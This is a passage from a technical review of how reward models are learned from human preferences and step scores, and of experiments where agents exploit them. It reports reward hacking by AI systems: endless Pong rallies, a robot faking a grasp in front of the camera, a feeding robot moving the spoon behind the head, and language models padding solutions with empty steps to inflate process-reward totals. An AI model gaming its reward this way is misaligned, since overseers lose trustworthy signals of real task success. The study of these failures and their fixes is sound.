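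The robot can gain more only by finding a complete trajectory whose score the network overestimates by more. Going back and forth between two forecasts doesn't help, because every rise is followed by an equal fall.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction for hand-designed rewards in a robot tracking task. A direct reward is the current value of $\Phi$ at each step, while a potential-based reward rewards improvement in $\Phi$. If the robot stays where $\Phi=0.8$ for ten steps, the direct reward totals 8, while the potential-based reward without discounting totals 0.

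Any set of step rewards can be written as changes in a running total, so the protection comes from limiting that total. A network that forecasts the final score takes the whole trajectory into account, and its designers can restrict its output to the range of possible scores. If that range is 0 to 1, the agent can never collect more than 1, however long the episode lasts. If a network instead scores each step separately between 0 and 1, the total can be as large as the number of steps.

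A designer can easily lose this cancellation by setting negative changes to zero, perhaps to make training more stable. The policy is then rewarded for every rise but not penalized for any fall, which is why the bicycle rode in circles.

Discounting can have a similar but milder effect. With $\gamma=0.99$, a rise of 0.9 followed by a fall of 0.9 on the next step gives a net discounted reward of $0.9-0.99\times0.9=0.009$, which the agent can collect repeatedly. Using $\gamma g_t-g_{t-1}$ as the reward removes this gain.

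The training algorithm also has to credit each action with later rewards. If it counts only the action's own reward, as in the turn-reward update of Liu, Wang and colleagues, an action that temporarily raises the forecast gets credit for the rise, and a later action is blamed for the fall. But their update adds an advantage for the whole trajectory, which may offset this.

If the true score $G$ replaces the last forecast $g_T$, the final reward becomes $G-g_{T-1}$ and the rewards add up to exactly $G$. No policy can then gain from the way the score is divided. This requires a true score for every new trajectory, which a program that checks a language model's final answer can supply. With a frozen reward model, the agent's rewards add up to $g_T$ instead, so it can gain from any trajectory whose final score the model overestimates.

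## What if people do not judge a segment by the sum of its steps?

Even with unlimited labels, a reward model can learn the wrong rewards if raters do not judge segments by the sum of their steps' rewards. Knox and colleagues (2022) give the example of two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no crash, while the second includes a penalty for the scrape. The researchers suspect that most people would prefer the second.

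The sum leaves out how good the situation was at the start and end of a clip. In chess, where the reward comes only at the end, every clip from the middle of a game has the same sum. The sum also includes the effects of luck, so a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high sum, although buying the ticket was a poor decision.

### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare how far each segment departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this quantity regret:

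$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best expected return obtainable from state $s$, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $A^*$ is their difference $Q^*-V^*$, the optimal advantage. A segment of optimal actions has zero regret, and any mistake makes regret positive. The probability of preferring a segment is again a logistic function:

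$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2)-\text{regret}(\sigma^1))}} .$$

If transitions are deterministic, the intermediate values cancel, and the regret of a $k$-step segment is $V^*(s_0)$ minus both the segment's total reward and $V^*(s_k)$. Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1, so $V^*(s_0)=-5$. After two steps towards the destination, three remain, and the regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. After two steps away, seven remain, and the regret is $-5-(-2-7)=4$. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each equally often, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the first about 98% of the time.

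The regret-based and sum-based models agree on complete drives that begin in the same state, as long as nothing is random. They differ on clips that stop partway. Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of regret-based comparisons always identifies the optimal policies, even if raters never make mistakes, whereas comparisons of sums may not.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants first learned these values as amounts of money and practised driving the van. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They knew the true reward,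 so they could calculate the sum and the regret of every clip.

The average loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to assigning typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% to the choices people made. The regret model fit best but left much of people's behaviour unexplained. In a more direct test, which used pairs whose sums differed by a fixed amount, people's choices still depended on how much each clip had improved the van's prospects, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

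With roughly 20 to 90 human preferences, the regret model also produced a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. But the researchers had collected some of these preferences only to help the summed-reward model, and without them that model's policies did worse than random movement.

Regret is hard to use in practice because it depends on $V^*$, which depends on the reward being learned. Changing the candidate reward can change the best policy and therefore every segment's regret. Knox and colleagues had to approximate these values even on small grids.

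### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most developers still fit reward models as if people compared segments by their summed rewards. In 2023, Knox and colleagues asked what such a model learns if raters actually judge by regret. The usual loss compares the totals of some number $g(s,a)$ over two segments, but it does not require $g$ to be a reward. If people compare total advantages, the best fit is $g=A^*$, and the developer mistakes a learned approximation of the optimal advantage for the reward.

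If the approximation of $A^*$ were exact, treating it as the reward would be harmless, because $A^*$ is a shaped version of the true reward and has the same optimal policies, whatever discount factor the agent uses. In 100 gridworlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from advantages fitted to 100,000 preferences than from the true reward.

However, a learned advantage will contain errors, and these matter most in a loop, a sequence of steps that ends in the state where it began. Suppose a van is next to its destination and each step reduces the reward by 0.05. The van can finish, or move away and come back. The table gives the true advantages and a set of imperfect estimates.

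| Step | True advantage | Learned advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 0 | −0.10 |
| Step away | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Return | 0 | +0.20 |

The learned values for stepping away and returning add up to +0.05. If the agent treats these values as rewards, finishing at once earns −0.10, while going round the loop 100 times first earns 4.90. Each lap adds 0.05, so the agent never finishes. If the agent instead picks the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, it finishes immediately, because finishing has an advantage of −0.10 and stepping away has −0.15. The learned values rank the actions correctly here, and the error comes only from adding them up.

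A constant error can have the same effect. The loop's true advantages total −0.10, so adding more than 0.05 to each step makes the total positive. Comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal this constant. Errors in the other direction can make every loop's total negative, so the agent always ends the episode, even when it should continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation on 90 gridworlds of at most ten cells. The best policy ended the episode in 60 of them and kept moving forever in the other 30. They learned advantages from 10, 100 or 1,000 synthetic preferences based on regret, using segments of one or two steps, with and without noise in the choices, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared an agent that added up the learned advantages as rewards with one that chose the action with the highest advantage.

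The two agents performed equally in 1,005 runs, though not necessarily well, since both could fail when the learned advantages ranked actions wrongly. In 73 of the 75 runs where they differed, the sign of the largest loop total correctly predicted which agent did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. The experiment therefore strongly supports loops as the cause. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, because the grids were tiny.

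If the highest learned value in every state is 0, no loop can have a positive total. A developer could ensure this by subtracting the highest value in each state from all the values in that state. In the van example, finishing then earns 0 and the loop totals −0.05. This adjustment removed every difference between the two agents on the 90 grids. But Knox and colleagues advise against it because it can change the optimal policies if raters do judge by sums.

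They prefer to let segments run past the end of an episode. After the van arrives, it stays in the final state, called an absorbing state, and every further step has a reward of 0. A three-step clip might then contain one step to the destination and two steps of waiting there. Comparing this clip with one in which the van is still travelling reveals any constant added to the rewards of the real steps, as comparing clips of different lengths does.

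In tests on 30 larger gridworlds, including absorbing-state transitions brought the highest learned value in each state closer to 0 but not all the way, with a larger effect when there were more labels. Without these transitions, agents that used the advantage as a reward performed poorly. One caption in the paper attributes the improvement to the other kind of agent, but the main text and the appendix support attributing it to the agents that used the advantage as a reward.

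Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake does surprisingly little harm on average, which may explain why the summed-reward model works so well even though it describes people's judgments poorly. But they warn that, even with absorbing-state transitions, "arbitrary bias to seek or avoid termination is frequently introduced". These findings can both be true, since most runs may be unaffected while a few never finish. Nobody has worked out what determines the largest loop total, so a developer can't count on the bias being harmless.

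Chatbots largely avoid the problem because developers usually train them to maximise the score of one answer at a time. Knox and colleagues point out that choosing the highest-scoring answer is the right way to use an advantage. If developers instead added up the scores from every turn, a small positive error in each could reward the chatbot for prolonging the conversation.

### Order, worst moments and hidden progress

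Regret is still a sum over steps, of advantages rather than rewards, but some judgements are not sums. Early and colleagues mention the peak-end rule from psychology, under which people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. People may also care about the order of events, or about something that happened earlier and no longer shows in the state.

The simplest case is a rater who cares about the order of steps. Suppose the rater always prefers a clip in which the car indicates and then turns to one in which it turns and then indicates. If the state doesn't record whether the car has already indicated, both clips contain the same two steps. Their rewards then have the same sum, whatever reward each step gets, so the model predicts that each clip will be preferred half the time. The loss on each such pair stays at 0.69 however many labels the developer collects,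 and the learned reward doesn't favor indicating first. If the state does record the indicator, turning with it on and turning with it off are different steps and can get different rewards, so the sum can represent the preference.

A rater who judges by the worst step can distort the fitted rewards without leaving any such sign. Suppose the rater values a calm step at 1, a brisk step at 3 and a near miss at −2, and scores each clip by its lowest value. Each labelled clip has three steps and is one of three kinds: all calm (score 1), all brisk (3), or two brisk steps and one near miss (−2). The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these scores.

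Only differences between clip scores affect the predicted choices, so let the learned reward for a calm step be 0. An all-brisk clip scores 2 more than a calm one, so each of its three steps gets ⅔. The clip with the near miss scores 3 less than the calm one, and its two brisk steps contribute $\tfrac43$, so the near miss gets $-3-\tfrac43=-\tfrac{13}{3}$. These rewards predict the probability of every choice exactly.

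Now suppose the car can keep up brisk driving only by having one near miss every eight steps. Those eight steps earn

$$7\times\tfrac23-\tfrac{13}{3}=\tfrac13,$$

while eight calm steps earn 0. An agent trained on these rewards therefore prefers the near misses, although the rater would score the whole drive −2 and a calm drive 1. Every three-step window along the way has the correct learned score, apart from the constant that the comparisons leave open. This doesn't protect against exploitation, because correct windows limit the error only when the value of a whole drive really is a sum. The fit set the penalty for a near miss high enough to outweigh two brisk steps in a short clip, but seven brisk steps outweigh the penalty.

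A per-step reward model makes a different mistake when the state omits progress that affects the reward. In the Key task of Early and colleagues, the agent must fetch a key before it can earn reward in the treasure zone, but the state doesn't show whether it has the key. Suppose one labelled trajectory spends a step in the key zone and then ten in the treasure zone, and scores 10. Another spends ten steps in the treasure zone without the key and scores 0. If all other steps are worth 0, the only exact fit gives 10 to each step in the key zone and 0 to each step in the treasure zone. An agent maximizing this learned reward would stay in the key zone for the whole episode. After 100 steps there, its learned return would be 1,000 and its true return would be 0.

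Adding a trajectory that spends ten steps in the key zone and scores 0 rules out this fit, but no fixed rewards match all three scores. Least squares gives about 0.05 for a step in the key zone and 0.50 for a step in the treasure zone. The best policy under these rewards goes straight to the treasure without the key and still has a true return of 0. A developer might notice that this fit, unlike the first, predicts the scores badly.

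### Teaching raters to fit the model

A developer can try to change how raters judge segments instead of changing the model to fit the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group steered towards judging segments by sums or by regret. Most of the experiments used the delivery grid.

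In the first experiment, the software displayed each clip's sum or regret while participants compared clips. This was a proof of concept, since it requires knowing the true reward. In the second, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them practice with feedback. A follow-up used the same training but collected preferences in a different, space-themed grid. Another experiment changed only the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the sum group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

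The table shows how many choices an error-free version of the target model predicted correctly.

| Intervention | Target | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the values | Sum | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the values | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Sum | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new grid | Sum | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new grid | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
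| Different question | Sum | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Different question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the original grid, showing people the values and training them both had large effects. In the new grid, training shifted judgements only towards sums. Changing the question also had a significant effect only for sums. For regret, accuracy fell slightly, although the paper's summary marks this as a small improvement. A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. There, the regret question lowered agreement with the regret model from 65.9% to 61.2%, but the change was not significant.

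In all four control groups in the table, regret predicted people's choices better than sums did. This supports the 2022 result, although it comes from overlapping researchers and similar tasks. Because regret already predicted choices better, there was less room for improvement when it was the target. Participants who had learned to use sums rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. But regret was more tiring to apply. In the new-grid experiment, participants trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at calculating regret.

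Better agreement with the model didn't always produce a better reward. Participants trained on sums in the original grid gave labels that fitted the summed-reward model well, but rewards learned from those labels led to near-optimal policies less often than rewards learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the data contained too few comparisons between clips that ended early and clips that didn't to determine the constant. Adding 50 synthetic comparisons of this kind improved the results.

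The samples were small. The experiment that displayed values had about 40 participants per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment for poor understanding or inattention. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so some of the difference between these groups may be due to who remained. All the tasks were gridworlds, and participants had learned the true reward before they gave any preferences.

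Teaching raters to use sums also removes information they would otherwise provide. Raters were told in training not to choose a path just because the van looked likely to score more later. If they apply this rule to the car by the wall, they should prefer the clip where the crash is about to happen. A summed-reward model can still learn to penalise crashes if other labelled clips show them, but if none do, a frozen reward model has no evidence that crashing is bad. Regret labels would penalise the approach to the wall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of label so that an algorithm can learn from each.

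## Have policies exploited such rewards in games and simulated robots?

Exploitation raises the learned reward and lowers the true one, so researchers have to measure both to demonstrate it. Most experiments report only the finished agent's true score, but a low score could also mean that the agent never maximised the learned reward. Two studies, from 2018 and 2022, report both in detail, but the best-known cases are older and less fully documented.

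### Endless rallies and a false grasp

Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent on a reward fitted to 5,000 comparisons, all collected at the start. A program made the comparisons from the game's true reward. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

The clips came from an untrained policy. A player who moves at random loses nearly every point in Pong, so the clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. Their labels would have taught the reward model a lot about missing the ball but hardly anything about scoring. Labelling mistakes can't be the cause, because a program compared the clips using their true rewards. The best explanation is that the policy came to behave in ways the labelled clips didn't cover. Christiano and colleagues also blame the change in the agent's behaviour during training.

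This is a mild case, though, because the true score may never have fallen during training. An agent that never wins or loses a point scores 0, while a random player scores about −21. The paper plots only the true score. The rallies show that the learned reward was incomplete, but not that the agent gave up true reward to get more learned reward.

The robot in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* failed for a different reason. It was supposed to grasp objects, but it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

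The cause here is clearly that raters misjudged what they saw. They watched the false grasp and approved of it, so the behaviour was in the labelled data. Dividing the credit differently among the steps would not have helped, because the whole clip was wrongly rated as good, and more labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the error.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested what happens when the labels stop. They first trained agents on nine games in the usual loop, using recordings of an expert player and 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips. The agents got 500 of the comparisons at the start and the rest during training. The researchers then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

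The new agent started with a finished reward model, but it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the one run plotted for each of these three games, the learned return climbs while the game score collapses. In the usual loop, with some extra labels generated from the expert's recordings, agents had reached about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye.

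Similar drops occurred while new labels were arriving, especially when the labels contained errors, but those drops were temporary. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

A program had again made the comparisons using the true rewards, so two possible causes remain. The researchers' explanation points to undetermined credit. They compared the true and learned rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and found that the two generally agreed better over the longer stretches. They conclude that the looser fit over short stretches makes a learned reward exploitable in games where imprecise timing matters. For example, if a model gives the reward for approaching a treasure instead of for picking it up, an agent can earn reward by repeatedly approaching and retreating, much as the parcel robot picked up parcels without delivering them.

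Timing errors within a clip are probably not the whole explanation. If the frozen model had assigned the right total to every 25-step stretch of the new agent's play, its total error could not have exceeded 12 times its largest single-step error, however long the agent played. The learned return rose dramatically, which suggests that many stretches had the wrong total. Correct labels on those stretches would have revealed the problem, so the new agent had probably also moved outside the labelled data.

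Even error-free comparisons also don't determine the sizes of the rewards. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 loses to a clip worth 11 in the same way as it loses to one worth 100. Suppose a model assigns 0, 2 and 3 to clips that are truly worth 10, 11 and 100. It predicts the winner of every comparison. But for every two clips, a policy that alternates between the worst and the best has a learned return of 3 and a true return of 110, while a policy that always produces the middle one has a learned return of 4 and a true return of 22.

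Something like this may have happened in Seaquest, where a submarine has to collect divers and bring them to the surface. The agent never learned to resurface and scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues say that the comparisons did not capture how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies. They also blame their own change to the game, which left only a small penalty for running out of air.

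A control experiment could test whether the exploit came from the labels or from the choice of clips. The researchers would fit the reward model to the true reward of every step in the same clips, then train a new agent on it. If the new agent no longer exploited the reward, the original labels would be the cause, because they did not determine how to divide credit among the steps or how large the rewards should be. If it still did, the clips did not cover the behaviour well enough. The game provides the true step rewards, so the experiment would take little extra work, but Ibarz and colleagues did not run it.

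### What changed with human raters

Ibarz and colleagues ran a control for misread judgements. In some experiments they replaced the labelling program with human contractors and kept the rest of the method the same, including the supply of new labels. Human labels worked about as well as the program's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

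In Pong and Breakout, the raters valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so under the resulting reward it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the score has no penalty for dying, they marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. They also seemed to prefer clips in which the agent explored in a particular direction, perhaps to encourage this, but the agent got stuck repeating fruitless movements.

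Random labelling errors are a competing explanation, since the contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added errors at that rate to the program's labels, performance fell only slightly in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge, so the poor result there has at least two causes. In Pong and Breakout, the evidence favours misread judgements. Continuing to collect labels did not solve the problem, because the raters kept rewarding the same thing.

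Whether the raters were wrong depends partly on how the true reward is defined. The experiment uses the game's score, but a rater who dislikes seeing the character die may want something other than a high score.

### Accurate rewards and poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that a bad reward model can do well on comparisons it was not trained on. The experiments used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

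The researchers trained an expert agent on the true reward, then produced trajectories by mixing different amounts of random action into its behaviour. A program compared whole trajectories by their true returns, making 52,326 comparisons per task. The researchers then fitted a reward model, froze it and trained a new agent on it. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the new agent's result first and the expert's second, averaged over three runs.

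| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the new agent has a higher learned return than the expert but a lower true return. The training algorithm therefore raised the learned return as intended, and the fault lies in the learned reward. A fourth task, in which a simulated cheetah runs, shows why it matters to compare both returns. With 52,326 comparisons, the new agent's true return was about a third of the expert's, but its learned return was also lower, at 191 compared with 816. The learned reward ranked the two agents correctly, and the new agent had failed to maximise it.

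The accuracy test did not reveal the problem because its trajectories came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data. Neither set contained the behaviour that the new agents discovered. The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head.

The feeding robot's reward model had learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller absolute distance. Suppose the spoon is $x$ centimetres in front of the mouth. At $x=10$, the true reward $-|x|$ and the learned reward $-x$ are both −10. At $x=-20$, where the spoon is behind the head, the true reward is −20 but the learned reward is +20.

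Nearly all the labelled trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the two formulas give the same reward at every step, so even perfect per-step labels would hardly have distinguished the formulas. The cause is therefore behaviour outside the labelled data, and this is the clearest such case among the three tasks.

Reacher is harder to classify. In the labelled data, joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward, and the model learned a small positive weight on speed. The policy then spun the arm much faster than any arm in the data, so the small weight produced a large predicted reward. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed joint angles and speeds from the model's input. The spinning was outside the labelled data, but training on true per-step rewards might also have taught the model that speed was worthless. The control described for the Atari games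 would show how much each cause contributed.

As a partial substitute, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the true and learned step rewards with EPIC, which ignores scale and potential-based shaping and is zero when two rewards differ only in those ways. In one comparison, the distance was 0.23 on the labelled steps and 0.60 on the trained agent's steps. With a larger network, it fell to 0.21 on the labelled steps but rose to 0.71 on the agent's. Undetermined credit would cause errors on the labelled steps themselves. There was some error there, but most of it appeared only when the agent moved away from those steps.

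The 52,326 comparisons also contain less information than their number suggests, because they are all the possible pairs of just 324 trajectories. Each comparison depends on the difference between two vectors of counts, and 324 vectors have at most 323 independent differences. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 (40 trajectories) to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but the true return in Reacher fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

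### Missing information and noisy labels

In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, although the comparisons used to train it still depended on the food. The agent trained with this reward model moved the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded 4% of the time. When the food was visible to the reward model, the agent succeeded 97% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so information about the food was necessary for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

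This failure is a case of misread judgements, because the model is fitted as if the judgements depended only on its inputs. It also shows up differently, since the EPIC distance from the true reward was already 0.68 on the labelled steps, compared with 0.17 for the model whose inputs included the food. A developer without the true reward could not calculate these distances, but might notice that the model fits the labels poorly.

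Noisy labels made the policies much worse, even though the reward models still predicted unseen comparisons accurately. To produce these labels, the program chose between trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry model instead of always picking the better one, which changed fewer than 3% of the labels. Occasional mistakes carry information about the size of a difference, as noted earlier, but that information may be useful mainly where there are labels. On the labelled steps of the feeding task, noisy labels gave a slightly better reward than error-free ones, with an EPIC distance of 0.14 instead of 0.17. On the trained agent's steps they gave a slightly worse one, with a distance of 0.16 instead of 0.13. These gaps are small and come from three runs, so the explanation is tentative.

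Labelling the new agent's own trajectories did not fix the problem, even over 50 rounds, whereas new labels did stop the exploitation in the Atari games. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. One difference is that the Atari labels were for 25-step clips, while Tien and colleagues compared whole trajectories, which leave more ways to divide the credit among steps. Repeating their experiment with short clips from the same trajectories would test whether this difference matters.

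*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning (2024)* calls this kind of error "reward confusion" and relates it to a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent trained on the true reward can learn to run right instead of getting the coin. An agent that learns from preferences can pick up the wrong goal in the same way, but it can also pick it up earlier, when the reward model is fitted.

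### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These studies used small networks by current standards, so their success rates are weak evidence of what a similar experiment would produce today. In a more recent test, Metz and colleagues used frozen reward models in ten environments, including simulated robots and driving. A program supplied six types of feedback, including comparisons and ratings of segments.

Most learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward on separate validation data from the simulated robots, but a strong correlation did not predict a good agent. Agents for Ant, a four-legged robot, did significantly worse than agents trained on the true reward, even though the correlation was high. The correlation was lower for a humanoid robot, yet some of its agents came close to expert performance.

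These results agree with the failure of the accuracy test in 2022, but they don't establish exploitation. They compare true returns, so the Ant agents may have failed to maximise the learned reward, as the cheetah agent did. To find out, one could compare the learned returns of the expert and the new agent. If the new agent's is higher, the reward is at fault, and refitting it with true step rewards for the same segments would test whether undetermined credit is the cause.

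Other recent work optimises the learned reward with a planner instead of a trained policy. The planner samples many possible sequences of actions, scores them with the learned reward and acts on the high-scoring ones. *Goodhart in the Planner (2026)* studies such planners at deployment and reports that they exploit rewards learned from human preferences. A planner can act on a loophole as soon as it samples a sequence that contains it, without the training a policy would need.

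In robots trained on visual rewards, success at the task can rise while one specific kind of failure also becomes more common. *CriticHack (2026)* looks for this pattern, which a comparison of learned reward with overall success would miss. The paper measures both success and the specific failure from the simulator's state, independently of the reward. Its control, a classifier trained on the simulator's own success labels, tests whether different feedback steers the robot away from the failure. This tests for faulty judgements, but it doesn't show how credit for a long segment was divided among its steps.

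### Agents trained on divided scores

The experiments on multiple-instance learning and return decomposition tested whether dividing a score among steps helps an agent learn, and graded the agents by their true return. They were not designed to look for exploitation caused by undetermined credit.

Early and colleagues fitted reward networks to trajectory scores and trained agents on the learned rewards. The network with a direct connection from the current step to the output produced the best agents. In the Timer and Lunar Lander tasks, these agents outperformed agents trained with the true reward and true hidden state. Errors in the step rewards can evidently help learning, as Christiano and colleagues had suspected. A gap between learned and true step rewards is therefore not evidence of exploitation.

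In Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three recurrent networks learned to collect the maximum reward of 49 for being on the landing pad. Agents trained with the best network then took off again and earned around 200 for hovering, but agents trained with the other two almost never earned anything for it.

These agents may have stayed down because the learned reward undervalued hovering, or because they never discovered how to collect the reward for it. The published true returns look the same in both cases. A simple check would be to use the two weaker reward models to score trajectories from the agents that did hover. If those models gave the hovering trajectories a lower total than the unsuccessful ones, the learned reward would be at fault. The true step rewards for the same training trajectories would then show whether the fault came from how the segment scores were divided among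 steps.

Return decomposition usually has built-in protection against exploitation. The methods of Gangwani et al., Ren et al. and Tang et al. get the true score of each new trajectory and update the step rewards as the agent trains. In the driving example, the smallest-norm fit overvalued a drive in which the car indicates twice. But as soon as the car tries this, the drive gets its true score of 0. This adds the equation $2x=0$, so the next exact fit assigns indicating a reward of 0.

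Good results in such experiments are therefore weak evidence about how a frozen reward model would perform. To test one, researchers could fit a step-reward model to a fixed set of scores, freeze it, and keep training the agent after its true return has peaked, recording both the true return and the return the model predicts throughout. Comparing this agent with a second one, trained on a model fitted to the true step rewards of the same trajectories, would show how much of any decline in true return came from the way the scores were divided among steps.

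## Have language models exploited step-level rewards?

Language models have exploited step-level rewards in several experiments since 2024. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer and so provide a true reward to compare with the learned one.

What we can conclude from each experiment depends on the source of its step labels. If people marked every step, the step rewards weren't inferred from coarser judgements, so the result is about process reward models in general. If the labels came from sampled continuations or from whole answers, the result is direct evidence about inferred rewards.

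### Padding a solution with useless steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) labelled a step correct if at least one of eight sampled completions reached the right answer. They trained a process reward model on these labels and then kept it fixed. They then trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the sum of the reward model's step scores and a success reward, which a program gives for a correct final answer.

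Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on the success reward alone raised this to 30.6%. Training on both the success reward and the step scores gave 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, less than half the model's accuracy before training. Adding an outcome reward model, which learns from whole-answer labels and gives a single score at the end, to the success reward gave 30.6% again.

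The step scores did harm because the model learned to write more and more short steps. In one example, the problem is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The solution starts with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which score above 0.9, and ends with steps that contain a single word or an emoji and score between 0.12 and 0.20. Its total reward was 146.42. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, so 40 empty steps at 0.13 each were enough to outweigh it.

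Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause without any training. They took correct solutions and either added nonsense steps at the end or repeated a step from the middle. Both changes raised the total reward far above that of the original solution.

A more accurate reward model would not have prevented this exploit. A pointless but harmless remark doesn't change a good solution's chance of success, so the remark's correct label is 1, and summing these labels rewards the model for every remark it adds. The exploit doesn't depend on ambiguity about which step deserves credit.

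### Two ways to limit the total

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step rewards. Let $q_k$ be the reward model's score after step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps. The method they call Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r_k = \min(q_k-\eta,\ 0).$$

The method they call Delta uses differences between neighbouring scores:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} q_k-q_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ q_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K.\end{cases}$$

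The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is always $q_1$, however long the solution is.

Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. The table compares it with two padded versions.

| Solution | Plain sum | Clip with $\eta=0.7$ | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 3.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Four steps, then 30 empty steps scoring 0.2 | 9.5 | −15 | 0.9 |
| Four steps, then 30 repeated steps scoring 0.9 | 30.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

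When the step rewards are simply summed, padding adds more reward than a correct answer, which adds 5. With Clip, empty steps lower the total and repeated good steps add nothing. With Delta, neither changes the total.

Clip can give a wrong solution more reward than a correct one. A correct solution with 30 low-scoring steps gets $5-15=-10$, while a wrong solution whose few steps all score above 0.7 gets 0. Delta avoids this, since its step rewards total at most 1 and a correct answer always gets more reward than a wrong one. But Delta's reward for a step depends on the next step, and policy-gradient algorithms credit a step only with rewards from that step onwards. These add up to $q_k$ if the solution continues and to 0 if it ends there, so the algorithm still has some bias towards writing another step. Applying Clip first removes that bias, because clipped scores are never positive.

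Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for the success reward alone. The two methods therefore stopped the exploitation, but the step scores then added less than one percentage point. On larger models, the combination beat the success reward on nearly every measure. Standardising the step scores, a common alternative, only delayed the problem, with accuracy falling from 29.7% after two passes through the training questions to 12.4% after five.

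### The sum and the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model in *Stop Summation* on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step. Their work is a useful control, because coarse labels can't fully explain exploitation if a policy also exploits a reward learned from careful labels on every step.

The reward model beat the best previously reported score on ProcessBench, a standard test of whether a model can find the first error in a solution. The researchers used it to train three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 MATH problems, then tested them on five sets of competition problems.

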